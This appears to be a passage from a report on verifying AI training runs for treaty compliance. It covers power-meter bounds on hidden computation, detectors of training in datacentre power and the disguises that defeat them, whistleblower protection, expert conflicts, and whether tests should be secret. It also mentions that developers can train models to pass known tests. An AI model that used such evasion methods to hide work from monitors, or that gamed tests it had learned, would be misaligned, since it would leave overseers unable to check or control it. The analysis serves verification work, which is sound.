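hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE) / r_hidden

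Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might use, and ΔE is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The cheat does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy saved for hidden work, so the total is still plausible for the declared work alone. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

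Using measurements on A100 chips, the researchers found that a power reading might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. The worst case fell to 5.9% with the largest set of extra checks, which included rerunning the declared work under the chip's observed operating conditions.

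If these percentages held for the 20,000 H100s and 66 days in the repaired specimen, the 41% schedule could hide 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the whole alleged run. At 5.9%, the limit on hidden work would be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the treaty limit. Power totals are therefore useful mainly alongside other checks.

Even an accurate total can't distinguish training from other work. More frequent power readings can help, because during training the chips switch about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

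A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day from consecutive five-minute readings, so the researchers also tested a stricter rule for whole days. The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but at least 87% of such runs were still detectable over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Small models trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. However, the evidence comes from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm.

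The monitor that Kimpson tested on one H200 and a small model instead compares the chip's electric current with recordings of declared work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of it, so the mistake was obvious. But when 18 of the 358 five-second stretches used to set the alarm threshold were training, the monitor in one test missed all the training that ran alongside declared work. It still caught more than 99% of openly run training, so trying it on a known example of such training would not have exposed the problem.

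These methods work only if the meter was in place during the run. An inspectorate that receives records of last year's training may find only the electricity supplier's half-hourly readings, which average out any power pattern that repeats every second.

### Exposed sources and interested experts

Every query can help the company identify the source. Suppose 40 employees could read the training log and 12 could read the invoice, but only 3 could read both. A letter to the supplier that mentions figures from both documents narrows the search to those three people. The inspectorate can reveal less by asking for a year of records from several sites, though this creates more work for everyone.

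Meetings are risky too. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send many employees to a building that the inspectorate controls, for visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical when the accused is a state. Its intelligence service might discover who talked, or it could threaten everyone who had the chance to talk.

The experts may also have conflicts of interest. Many people who understand large training runs work for the companies that carry them out, so a finding against the accused might benefit an expert's employer. The documents could also contain trade secrets that a rival would like to see. Some specialities are so small that the expert may know the source. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate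 students.

The Forensic Science Regulator expects experts to disclose anything that might undermine their impartiality. An inspectorate can go further by removing the company's name, giving each expert only the pages they need and consulting people with different employers. It can also secretly mix in records it knows to be genuine or forged. The guidance recommends such blind tests where possible but acknowledges that they are difficult to arrange.

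### Secret or open tests

The argument for keeping a test secret is that publishing it shows forgers how to pass it. Harack and colleagues raise the same concern about tests of AI models, because developers who know what a test contains can train a model to pass it.

If tests are secret, however, outsiders can't discover their mistakes or measure their false-alarm rates, and an accused company can't answer a finding if it doesn't know how the inspectorate reached it. A hostile government could also invent a test after seeing the record, to get the result it wanted. The Forensic Science Regulator requires enough information for other experts to examine the reasoning and for lawyers to cross-examine the witness.

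Harack and colleagues recommend open systems with secret test content, and a similar division would suit checks of training records. The inspectorate should publish its formulas, tolerances and measured error rates, since forgers can already look up the formulas and hiding them would mainly hinder honest checkers. It should keep secret the particular meter readings, repair tickets and delivery dates it plans to compare with a record, because a forger can't calculate these.

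To show that it didn't choose its comparisons to suit the result, the inspectorate could list them before it opens the folder and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After the case, it could show the list to the accused company or a court, which could check it against the fingerprint. Showing the list would spoil those comparisons for later use on the same site and dates, but a different run would have its own meter readings and repair tickets to check against.
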